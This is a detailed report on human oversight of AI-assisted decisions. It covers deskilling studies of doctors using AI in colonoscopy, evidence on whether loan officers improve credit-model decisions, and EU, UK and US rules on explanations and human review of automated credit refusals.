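They would like the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement experimentally. They expect lawmakers to find this too expensive, but it need not cost much. A bank could slip 50 files with known errors into its officers' work each year. It would then have repeated measurements, which a court lacks, and would know the right answer for each file.

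### Deskilling and the Polish colonoscopy study

Deskilling is the loss of a person's unaided ability after working with an automated aid. Unlike automation bias, which appears while the aid is on, deskilling appears when it is off. Both weaken oversight. An overseer who can no longer judge a case alone has little basis for questioning the system's answer.

The best-known evidence in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done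 without it in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

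The last column of the table shows that even with AI on, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it arrived, although this difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less skilled and the software made up for part of the decline. If so, trials that compare examinations with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group have already lost some skill. But the same pattern would appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

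There is some reason to suspect this. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. For more than a third of patients, the records don't include the reason for the examination. The researchers also didn't know how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they can't tell whether the doctors were hurrying.

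The largest fall was at the centre with the highest starting rate, where the rate dropped 12 points from 39.7%. An unusually good three months would tend to be followed by a more ordinary three months with or without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination didn't change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

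If the effect is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They could have started looking less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may instead shift their attention to tasks the software doesn't do, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating.

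### What later studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
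|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors in their own study had stopped, so any decline in skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software.

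The trial is too small to establish this reassuring conclusion. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it could not have detected a decline limited to polyps of that size.

A three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors found no decline either. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided examinations, and the others stayed about the same. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it, and suggests that the software may distract them with trivial growths. But the study didn't assign patients to AI at random,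 and invasive cancers are usually easier to see than small polyps. A hidden difference between the patients seems a more likely explanation than doctors missing half of the cancers.

No comparable study of underwriters seems to exist. Such a study would be harder to run, because a loan may take years to go bad, while a laboratory can confirm an adenoma within days. But a bank could give its officers old files on approved loans without the model's score, ask them to predict who repaid, and repeat the exercise with similar files every year.

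### Staff who learn with AI from the start

A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor risks losing. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion from the drafting of the AI Act, which warned that people who rely on AI miss opportunities to gain experience. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the same concern about young doctors who use a language model simply to get answers. They may get less practice at listing possible diagnoses and revising them as new information arrives.

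The Norwegian trial does not rule out this worry. Its inexperienced doctors were no worse after AI than before, but they had hardly improved either, after adjustment for differences between the patients. About 17 months passed between the first phase and the last, and people who are still learning ought to improve in that time. Perhaps these doctors were already as good as they were going to get, or AI had slowed their learning. A comparison group of trainees who never used AI would have helped to distinguish the two. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to judge their progress.

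A bank could face this problem sooner than a hospital, because it has no equivalent of doctors' long supervised training. If every file arrives with an AI recommendation, a junior loan officer may never have had to decide without one.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The clearest improvement came from showing physicians accuracy ratings alongside the AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light signal. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than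 those who did not (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A hospital may not see the same gain. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the other models had a good chance of spotting them. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, other models may well make the same one, and the light would then be green. Physicians might also learn to obey the light, replacing one kind of over-reliance with another.

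Another remedy is to have staff record their own judgment before they see the AI's, but the evidence that this works is weak. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no clear difference, and physicians in the CORA study still gave up right answers they had already recorded. Recording a first answer is still worthwhile because it lets a hospital calculate its staff's adoption and resistance rates. It also makes staff practise, though none of these studies measured whether that preserves their skill.

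Researchers have used planted errors mainly to test people, and much less often to teach them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attend a lecture on AI's limits and then do an exercise with a chatbot. This is closer to practice than a lecture alone. Hospitals most need to know whether staff who miss a planted error and are told about it catch more real ones a month later, but none of the trials described here tested this.

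Drills could still help by making errors less rare. A few planted errors would give the payslip clerk in the earlier example more reason to keep looking. The software would have to reveal each one as soon as he decided, before it could affect a real applicant.

The last remedy is regular work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose switching the system off for periods, in routine work or simulation, and auditing separately how well staff perform with and without it. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that alternating days with and without AI is enough. Doctors in that study did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, and their unaided detection still fell, though AI may not have caused the fall. The Norwegian results leave open the possibility that a longer break would work better.

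Switching AI off also leaves patients worse off if it helps them, as it seems to when their doctors are inexperienced. Radiologists can avoid this by reading old scans unaided and then comparing their answers with what happened to the patients. They would learn which cancers they had missed, which they wouldn't find out on an ordinary day without AI.

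## What loan officers add to an automated credit decision

A credit model can process far more payment records than a loan officer can, so an officer who only rereads those records is unlikely to improve on the model's score. She has a better chance with soft information, meaning facts about a borrower that are hard to put into a data field, such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit.

### From application to decision

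Underwriting is the work of deciding whether to make a loan and on what terms. When a model and an officer share it, it usually goes like this:

1. The customer applies, stating how much she wants to borrow and what she earns.
2. The bank adds data from other sources, such as her record with other lenders.
3. The model turns the data into a score, which corresponds to an estimated chance of default.
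4. The software compares that chance with a threshold, the highest risk the bank accepts.
5. It recommends approval or refusal, often with an amount, an interest rate and a term.
6. The officer accepts the recommendation, changes the terms or overrides it, perhaps after talking to the customer.

The threshold depends on what the bank gains and loses. Suppose a repaid loan earns 10 and a default loses 60, in hundreds of euros. If *p* is the chance of default, the average profit is

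10 × (1 − *p*) − 60 × *p* = 10 − 70 × *p*

The bank makes an average profit on a loan only when the probability of default, *p*, is below 10/70, or about 14%. One default cancels the profit on six good loans, so the bank has to refuse many people who would probably repay. For example, an applicant with an 18% chance of default will probably repay, but the bank loses an average of €260 on each loan to people like her.

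An officer who overrides a refusal because "she'll probably repay" has misunderstood it, since the score already implies that she probably will. The officer needs a reason to believe that her risk of default is below the 14% cutoff. If he thinks the cutoff is too strict, he should raise that with whoever sets it, because it affects every applicant.

### How strong a reason has to be

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 applicants an 18% chance of default, and the model is right on average. Loan officers ask all of them whether a relative would help with the payments. Assume that 60% of those who would repay have such support, compared with 40% of those who would default.

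| | Would repay | Would default | Chance of default | Profit from lending to all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family support | 492 | 72 | 12.8% | €60,000 |
| No family support | 328 | 108 | 24.8% | −€320,000 |
| All applicants | 820 | 180 | 18% | −€260,000 |

Without the interviews, the bank would refuse all 1,000 applicants and earn nothing. Interviewing them lets it lend to the 564 who have support and earn €60,000, or €60 per interview. The interviews are therefore worthwhile only if half an hour of an officer's time costs less than €60.

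The same fact would not justify approving a much riskier applicant. Support is 1.5 times as common among people who repay as among people who default, so it divides the odds of default by 1.5. For someone with a 40% chance of default, that lowers the risk to 31%, still more than twice the threshold. To approve that applicant, an officer would need a fact four times as common among people who repay. Soft information mostly justifies overrides for applicants close to the threshold.

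Soft information can also justify a refusal. If the model gives an applicant a 12% risk of default but he has no family support, his actual risk is 17%, and the bank should turn him down. An officer who looks for soft information only when he wants to save an application will miss these cases.

As with any override, the loan officer's reason has to be a fact the model lacks. The model's data may already include court records of an applicant's lawsuit, but probably not the news that the other side has agreed to pay the applicant next month.

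### Experiments with real lenders

The largest experiment compared human underwriters with an algorithm that made decisions by itself. It took place at an American company that bids against other lenders to buy car loans arranged by dealerships. From 2013, the company randomly assigned each application to an underwriter or the algorithm. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

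Those percentages are relative. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues put the profit on the underwriters' loans at 26.4%. The algorithm's profit was 2.7 percentage points higher, and its default rate was 1.6 points lower. The algorithm also charged 0.44 points more interest, which explains some of the extra profit but not the lower default rate.

The underwriters' incentives may explain part of the gap. The company placed restrictions on loans to high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters approved a cluster of risky loans just below that limit. They also offered lower interest rates than the algorithm set, which would have helped them win the bidding. Among loans just below the limit, the algorithm's were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years.

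Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky, complex ones. Yet banks often plan to give routine cases to software and hard ones to people. A case can be hard because many numbers interact or because an important fact is missing, and people have an advantage only when a fact is missing.

The car-loan experiment provides little evidence about having a human in the loop, because no underwriter saw the algorithm's recommendation. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) came closer to testing this. It studied 428 suppliers that sell goods on credit and so act as lenders to their customers. All of them used a platform whose neural network gives each customer a credit score and recommends a credit line. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider to move the recommended line up or down.

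Suppliers could lend more or less than the platform recommended without the slider, but the slider made this easier. After some suppliers received it, their departures from the recommended credit line grew 18% more than those of suppliers without it. Their customers' credit risk, measured by later payments and credit scores, also improved relative to the other group's. These suppliers had mostly shifted credit from some customers to others, without lending more overall.

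All of the improvement came from very opaque customers, meaning private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, the extra discretion made no measurable difference to credit risk. This fits the idea that a person helps when there is little data on a borrower. However, the study is several years old and models now have more data, so fewer borrowers may count as opaque today.

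When several suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but received more orders afterwards. A supplier might reasonably accept that because it also profits from the goods, whereas a bank that lends to a risky customer to keep him from a competitor can profit only from the loan.

### Officers with the final say

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made credit decisions alone until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. The company brought them back partly because a 24% interest rate cap limited how much the AI could charge risky borrowers, and partly because it wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses.

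The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend approval or refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer decides and has to write down the reasons.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans.

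| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | ¥12,109 (estimated) | ¥13,153 |

The loan officers raised profit, measured as a share of the money borrowers drew, by an average of 0.21 percentage points, but they reduced it on about 43% of loans.

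The average is uncertain because nobody knows what the company would have earned by following the AI. Chen and colleagues assume that if the AI's credit limit was half the officer's, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid in the same pattern. In their example, the AI recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8%, but the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew ¥100,000, and the company earned ¥5,933. Under their assumption, the company would have lent ¥50,000 on the AI's terms and earned ¥3,491, so the officer seems to have added ¥2,442.

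But the AI's terms earned more per yuan lent (7.0%, against 5.9%). If the borrower had drawn the full ¥100,000 that the AI allowed, its terms would have earned about ¥6,982, and the officer would have cost the company ¥1,049. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic because customers with higher limits borrow more in their data. That is good evidence for their assumption, though officers may also be giving higher limits to customers who need more money.

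Comparing kinds of loan is more informative than looking at the average, because the same assumptions apply to every kind. The last column of this table shows how much more or less the officers contributed on each kind than on other loans.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officers' contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | 12.7% | +0.46 |
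| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Notes discuss the business's prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| A client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Loan approved in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
| Officer was behind colleagues' usual pace that day | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
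| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

Soft information seems to have helped. In one case, an officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because he was renovating his home, and that the work was finished. But officers write these notes to justify loans they are approving. An officer who has decided to lend generously may look harder for something favourable to write, and the estimate of what the AI would have earned tends to favour generous lending. The gains from soft information also shrank, and some disappeared, when the researchers assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount under a lower limit.

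The largest loss was on borrowers with several lenders, which fits the car-loan result about complex cases. Chen and colleagues attribute this loss to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it does better. One officer told them that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." Their explanation may be right, but officers might also do worse on these loans because the loans are difficult to judge.

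In the two rows about personal contacts, a recommendation from a client gives the officer information about the borrower, but a shared home province may make her lenient. A bank could still use what an officer with a personal tie knows by letting her report it to a colleague, who then makes the decision.

The company had encouraged officers to compete by showing everyone's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. In July 2024 it began to evaluate them on two equally weighted measures, the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months. The loss linked to a shared province fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, and the gain linked to family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79. But officers who were behind their colleagues did worse than before, and so did those dealing with borrowers who had several lenders. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers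 with more at stake relied less on the AI. The company separated its loan officers from its sales department at about the same time, so the new evaluation may not be the only cause of these changes.

Profit is also an incomplete measure of a good decision, because an override can be profitable and still leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have. Few of these loans ended in a real loss for the company, partly because its collectors may contact a late borrower's relatives and business associates to shame him into paying, and money collected that way counts as profit.

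### The applicants nobody sees again

Chen and colleagues could study only approved loans, because Chinese data protection law prevents the company from keeping data on rejected applicants. They argue that this hardly affects their results. According to the company, officers rarely refuse an applicant whom the AI would approve, so the missing applicants are people whom both rejected, and the officers did not change those decisions.

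That is a fair answer if such refusals are as rare as the company says. But the data can't confirm that. The data would look the same if an officer had been turning away good applicants because of their accents, since the loans she approved might still perform very well. The data also can't show how many of the people whom both the AI and the officer refused would have repaid.

Assigning applications at random solves part of this problem. In the car-loan experiment, the underwriters and the algorithm started with similar applicants, so the difference in profit reflects how each chose and priced loans. But the experiment can't show which refused applicants would have repaid.

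A bank can test its model by lending to a small random sample of applicants just above its risk threshold. In the earlier example, an applicant with a 16% chance of default costs the bank €120 on average, so 100 such loans would cost about €12,000, which is what the bank loses on two defaults. If far fewer than 16 of the borrowers defaulted, the bank would know its model was too pessimistic about people like them. A default also hurts the borrower, so the bank should keep these loans small and check that applicants can afford the payments.

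### Whether more information makes better overseers

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) report a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The evaluators saw either limited or rich information about the applicant, and some also saw the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, but the size of the improvement depended on what the evaluators saw.

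In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that evaluators who saw the algorithm's rationale did not disagree with its recommendations much more often, but were better at choosing when to disagree. They did especially well when the rationale contradicted the recommendation. For example, the algorithm might recommend refusing a loan while listing a steady job and low debts among its main factors. An evaluator can spot this contradiction without knowing how the algorithm works, and it suggests that the particular recommendation may be wrong.

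The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases, and evaluators who disagreed with it too often made decisions worse. Wang and colleagues also found that differences in how people and algorithms judge applicants led, on their own, to more disagreement but not to better decisions. Officers rarely hear about wrongful refusals. According to ASU News, the main benefit was a reduction in these mistakes, with no significant rise in bad loans.

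Lu and Zhang likewise found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that evaluators at an Asian microloan company improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and the algorithm's explanations. These evaluators also showed less gender bias. Lu and Zhang were two of the three researchers behind the other experiment, so this one is not fully independent support.

An experiment in the United States suggests that loan officers can make better decisions when they see less detail from an AI. For *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited about 150 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 simplified versions of real applications, in five sets of ten, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. They had no AI for one set. For another, they saw the AI's estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. For the other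 three, they saw only whether that estimate was above a certain threshold.

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The specialists did 4 percentage points better, and decided about 7% faster, with a yes/no signal set at a cutoff of 50 than with the full score. Cutoffs at 30 and 70 brought no improvement over having no AI, so simplicity alone does not explain the gain.

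The full score contains everything in the yes/no signal and more, so a perfect reasoner could not do worse with it. But the specialists gave their own impressions too much weight. A specialist with a slightly bad impression of an applicant might see a score of 56, decide it was little better than a coin toss, and refuse. If she saw only that the score was above 50, she would treat the applicant like others with scores of 70 or 90 and might approve. Approval was the better choice because the experiment paid the same for correct approvals and correct refusals.

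A real bank would need a different cutoff. If it gains 10 when a loan is repaid and loses 60 when a borrower defaults, it should approve only applicants with at least an 86% chance of repaying, so a "yes" at 50 would lead officers to approve many bad loans.

A more important limit is that the specialists had no information that the AI lacked, because it had access to everything in the application they read and they couldn't talk to the applicant. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, so their best option was to follow it, and the yes/no signal helped by making them do so more often. An officer with soft information may need more than a yes/no signal. In the earlier example, family support justified an override at a risk of 18% but not at 40%, and an officer who saw only "refuse" could not tell those two applicants apart.

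Dreyfuss and Hoong also mention a fact-checking study in which simplified signals brought no benefit over full ones, so their result may not carry over to other tasks. Still, their result shows that giving an officer a more precise signal from the model may not help. The Chinese officers who asked for documents the AI had already processed also did worse, although this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the other factors. More information seems most useful when the model lacks it or when it reveals a fault in the model's recommendation.

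Yanting Chen and others studied a lender that first gave its officers a credit score as advice and later made the algorithm's decision the default, which officers could override. The advice did not reduce the officers' bias between local and non-local borrowers, but the default reduced it substantially. Officers made only modest changes to the algorithm's decisions. A bank that wants its officers to override only for good reasons might therefore have them start from the model's decision and explain any departure from it.

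### What to record about overrides

A bank has most reason to pay for an officer's judgment when the applicant is close to the approval threshold, the bank has little data on her, and the officer can talk to her and gains nothing personally from approving the loan. A review will seldom improve the decision for an applicant who is far from the threshold and has a long credit history, though she may still have a legal right to one.

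Whether the officers at a particular bank improve its decisions is something only its own records can show. Suppose officers override 200 refusals and 28 of the loans default. That is 14%, almost exactly the break-even rate, so the overrides look pointless. The picture changes when the bank separates them by reason:

| Officer's reason for approving | Loans | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
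| A relative confirmed that he would help with payments | 100 | 9 | €37,000 |
| Good impression of the applicant | 100 | 19 | −€33,000 |
| Both groups | 200 | 28 | €4,000 |

The bank should encourage the first kind of override and stop the second. To make this comparison, it needs to store the following for each decision:

- the score, the threshold, the version of the model and the terms it recommended;
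- the officer's decision and terms, including refusals of applicants whom the model would have approved;
- the specific fact behind an override, how the officer checked it and whether the model already had it;
- any personal tie to the applicant, and how many files the officer had handled that day;
- what happened to the loan.

A box marked "officer's discretion" would not be enough, because it doesn't distinguish a promise the officer has confirmed from a good impression of the applicant. Officers should also record interview information that did not change their decision. If they record family support only when they want to approve a loan, the bank can't tell whether such support predicts repayment or merely shows that the officer had already decided to approve the loan.

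## A loan applicant's right to an explanation and a human decision

A refused applicant may have a legal right to reasons, to a person's attention, or to both, whether or not loan officers improve the bank's decisions on average. Much depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the refusal, which means that someone considered the relevant facts and could realistically have reached a different result from the system's. Similarly, in guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities expect the involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An officer who clicks "confirm" on a refusal that the bank will send whatever he thinks is not meaningfully involved.

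Consider again the woman who wants €8,000 to replace a boiler. Suppose the bank uses the simple formula from the earlier discussion of explanations and recommends refusing anyone who scores below 420:

score = 500 + 10 × (years in current job) − 200 × (share of credit limit used)

According to the bank's data, the applicant has been in her job for one year and uses 60% of her credit limit, so she scores 390. The credit figure is out of date because she paid off a card last month and now uses 40%, which would raise her score to 430. The job figure is correct but misleading, because her new employer took over the firm where she had worked for nine years. An officer who was meaningfully involved could find out either fact and approve the loan, but one who only signs might be unable to act even if they knew both.

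### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Software may therefore refuse the boiler loan by itself, and a person may become involved only after she objects.

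In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for lenders to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions simply by putting an officer between the score and the decision letter. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

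The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. Otherwise the applicant could not get a proper explanation of the refusal. The agency would not have to give one because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that in its ruling, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If our applicant's 390 came from an agency and the bank almost never lent to anyone below 420, the agency's calculation would probably count as the decision, even with an officer's name on the letter.

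Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, take the judgment to mean that a decision remains automated whenever a person merely accepts a system's recommendation. That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but it goes somewhat further than the case did. The Court's argument about a gap between two companies doesn't apply to a bank that builds its own model, because the bank both makes the decision and holds the information. In that case, the question is whether the officer's involvement was meaningful.

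### What the explanation has to contain

People who face a solely automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information that made her credit look very good and said it had weighted certain data about her equally.

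An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The CJEU instead required the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if its model is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard.

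The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Our applicant's bank could write that it would have recommended approval if she had used no more than 45% of her credit limit, or if she had been in her job for at least four years. She would see that the bank had the wrong credit figure, and the mention of four years might prompt her to bring up the takeover.

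This kind of explanation compares the applicant with the cut-off, so it doesn't depend on the choice of an "average" applicant, as feature weights do. But when a model has thousands of inputs, many different changes could alter the decision, and the bank still chooses which ones to mention.

A company can't refuse to explain just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The EU's Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. Bank officers can't explain a score bought from an agency if the agency withholds how it was produced, so the bank has a practical reason to secure that information in its contract.

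### A right to review even when an officer took part

EU consumer credit law now avoids much of the argument over whether a decision is "solely" automated. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on credit agreements for consumers and repealing Directive 2008/48/EC* (2023) applies from 20 November 2026, through national laws. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a bank can't avoid it by adding a loan officer to the process.

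Our applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can give the bank her point of view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. In the refusal letter, the bank must tell her that the assessment was automated, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the result.

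The same article limits what the reviewer may do. He can approve the loan only if the assessment indicates that the applicant is likely to repay it as agreed. He can't base the assessment on her credit history alone, and he can't use social networks as a source or use sensitive data such as health information. If an applicant blames her missed payments on an illness, the reviewer would do better to ask for evidence that her income has recovered than to assess the illness.

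Article 18 doesn't specify who must do the review or how much time the reviewer needs. A bank could send the file back to the officer who signed the refusal, and he might sign it again. The right to a review protects the applicant much less if the reviewer has no more freedom to change the decision than he had the first time.

### The rules in Britain and the United States

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful has to consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, which includes credit scoring. The Act's rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

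The Act also removed the general ban on solely automated decisions, except those that use sensitive data. A British bank can therefore let software refuse our applicant, but it must give her information about the decision and let her respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards do not apply if an officer was meaningfully involved from the start, which gives the bank a reason to overstate his involvement.

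In its published guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, expects reviewers to check a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, to have the authority and competence to go against it, and to weigh it against all the available data and other relevant factors. By that standard, a loan officer who sees only a score of 390 and a recommendation to refuse isn't meaningfully involved, however carefully he looks at them.

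The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles for a person working with AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The last two correspond roughly to a human in the loop and a human on the loop, so an officer who confirms refusals is an approver.

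Mills calls human oversight important but "not a simple safeguard". Oversight weakens when reviewers have too much work, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. Firms have to decide where they need human approval, what reviewers should see, and how to record reviewers' challenges to the model. The review's recommendations to the FCA create no new duties, but they are useful for a bank because they treat the reviewer's working conditions as part of the control.

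American law focuses on the reasons for a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. Our applicant might learn that the reasons were "length of employment" and "high use of existing credit". If the credit figure was wrong, she could correct it, but the Act gives her no right to have a person reconsider her application.

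The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied this duty to complex models in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. It said that lenders can't use a model if doing so leaves them unable to give accurate reasons, and that picking the nearest phrase from the sample form isn't enough if the real reason was something else. Such circulars only interpret the law, and the bureau can withdraw them, as it did with dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

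### What applicants do with an explanation

An explanation should help people challenge wrong decisions, but some explanations make them worse at it. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, asked 8,860 British adults to imagine they were the applicant in five invented credit decisions and to accept or challenge each one. Participants earned money for correct answers. Two decisions were right, and three were wrongful refusals, each with a different kind of error.

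The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used, with their sources and the average for past applicants. The second showed only the factors the algorithm had considered, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both but left out the unused data, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to the third.

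The second column of the table gives the share of correct judgments with the full list of data. The other columns show how many percentage points higher or lower the share was with each of the other explanations.

| Decision | All available data | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based too heavily on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
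| Refusal that ignored a relevant factor | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

In the wrong-data case, the algorithm had recorded a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. Participants could find the error by comparing two entries, which a shorter list may have made easier. In the last kind of refusal, the algorithm had ignored an income of £280,000. Participants had to judge that this mattered, and they did so less often after seeing how the algorithm worked. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether the rule was good.

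People were also more confident with the explanations that helped them less. Of those given the full list of data, 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups. A bank that asked its customers which letter they preferred might well choose a less helpful one.

The experiment used a simplified algorithm and invented applicants. A refusal counted as wrong if it contradicted the researchers' prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. Every group received an explanation, so the results don't show whether having an explanation is better than having none. Each type of error also appeared in only one case, and the cases differed in other ways. Still, participants in every group recognised the two correct decisions more than 90% of the time, so they weren't just challenging every decision.

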